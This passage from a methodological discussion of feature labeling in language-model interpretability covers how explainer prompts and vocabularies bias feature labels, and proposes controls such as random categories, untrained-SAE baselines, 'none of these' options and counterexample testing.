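O'Reilly and colleagues did not use WordNet, so their results don't show whether WordNet's categories fit other languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that similar features in two languages don't establish that a linguistic distinction transfers. Researchers need to test the same distinction, and the effect of changing the feature, in each language. For a feature labeled "kinds of animal", they would test translations of *dog* and *bird* as well as animal words with no exact English equivalent.

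### Categories hidden in prose

Labels written in free prose instead of WordNet terms still rely on human categories. *Beyond Token Scale*, where each feature covers a passage of 128 tokens, prompts the explainer to give a shared "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and to ignore individual trigger words. These instructions make sense for features of whole passages, but they fix in advance which kinds of pattern the explainer should look for.

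Meng and colleagues filtered their training labels with a prompt that has a different bias. It instructs the judge to compare the meaning and the linguistic or structural role of the marked words, and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the sentence. A verbalizer trained on the surviving labels will probably be biased toward local descriptions. Someone who sees the resulting label, perhaps just "forever", can't tell that the filter discouraged topic-only labels.

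A semantic regex at least shows its categories in the label. The categories behind a prose label may come from the prompt, its examples, or the explainer's tendencies, which makes them harder to notice and to remove in an experiment. Publishing the full prompt with a set of labels would help, although it would not show what the explainer learned from its training text.

### Safeguards for choosing and testing labels

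Before claiming that features match a set of categories, researchers should check how well the features match random categories. For WordNet, they could replace each category with a random group of equally common words and search for the best-matching feature again. Chance matches are more likely in a larger dictionary. Suppose a random group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of closely matching any one feature. If the chances are independent, the group will match at least one feature about 10 percent of the time in a dictionary of 1,000 features, and about 91 percent of the time in a dictionary of 24,576.

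In their work on image models, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, so that a larger dictionary doesn't score higher simply because it has more chances to match. An SAE trained on a randomized language model would be a useful further control, because it could show how much of the match depends on what the model learned.

Explainers should also be able to answer "none of these". In *Beyond Token Scale*, the model that scores a label can reply that no passage fits, and features with no matches still count in the average. But the prompt for writing the label offers no such choice, so every feature gets a description. Semantic regexes could include a unit for "no clear pattern", which would be more accurate than a long list of unrelated alternatives. Researchers could mix in sets of random passages to check that the explainer uses this unit properly. Human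 annotators need the same check, since in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences.

Labeling the same features with two vocabularies would show which conclusions depend on the choice of vocabulary. One set of labels could use strings, lexemes and fields, and the other parts of speech, grammatical endings and topics. If later layers looked more abstract under both, the trend would be more believable. Where the two labels for a feature differ, the difference suggests which near misses to test, as with the musician feature.

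Finally, researchers should settle on a label before testing it on new text from several sources. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider selected examples alone weak evidence for a label. Evidence is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger still if it also holds up against difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The right counterexamples depend on the label. A feature for past tense should stay active when *walked* becomes *jumped*, but a feature for the lexeme WALK should not. A feature for walking in general should respond to *strolled* but not to *walked* in "the batter walked", where it means that a baseball player was given a free base.
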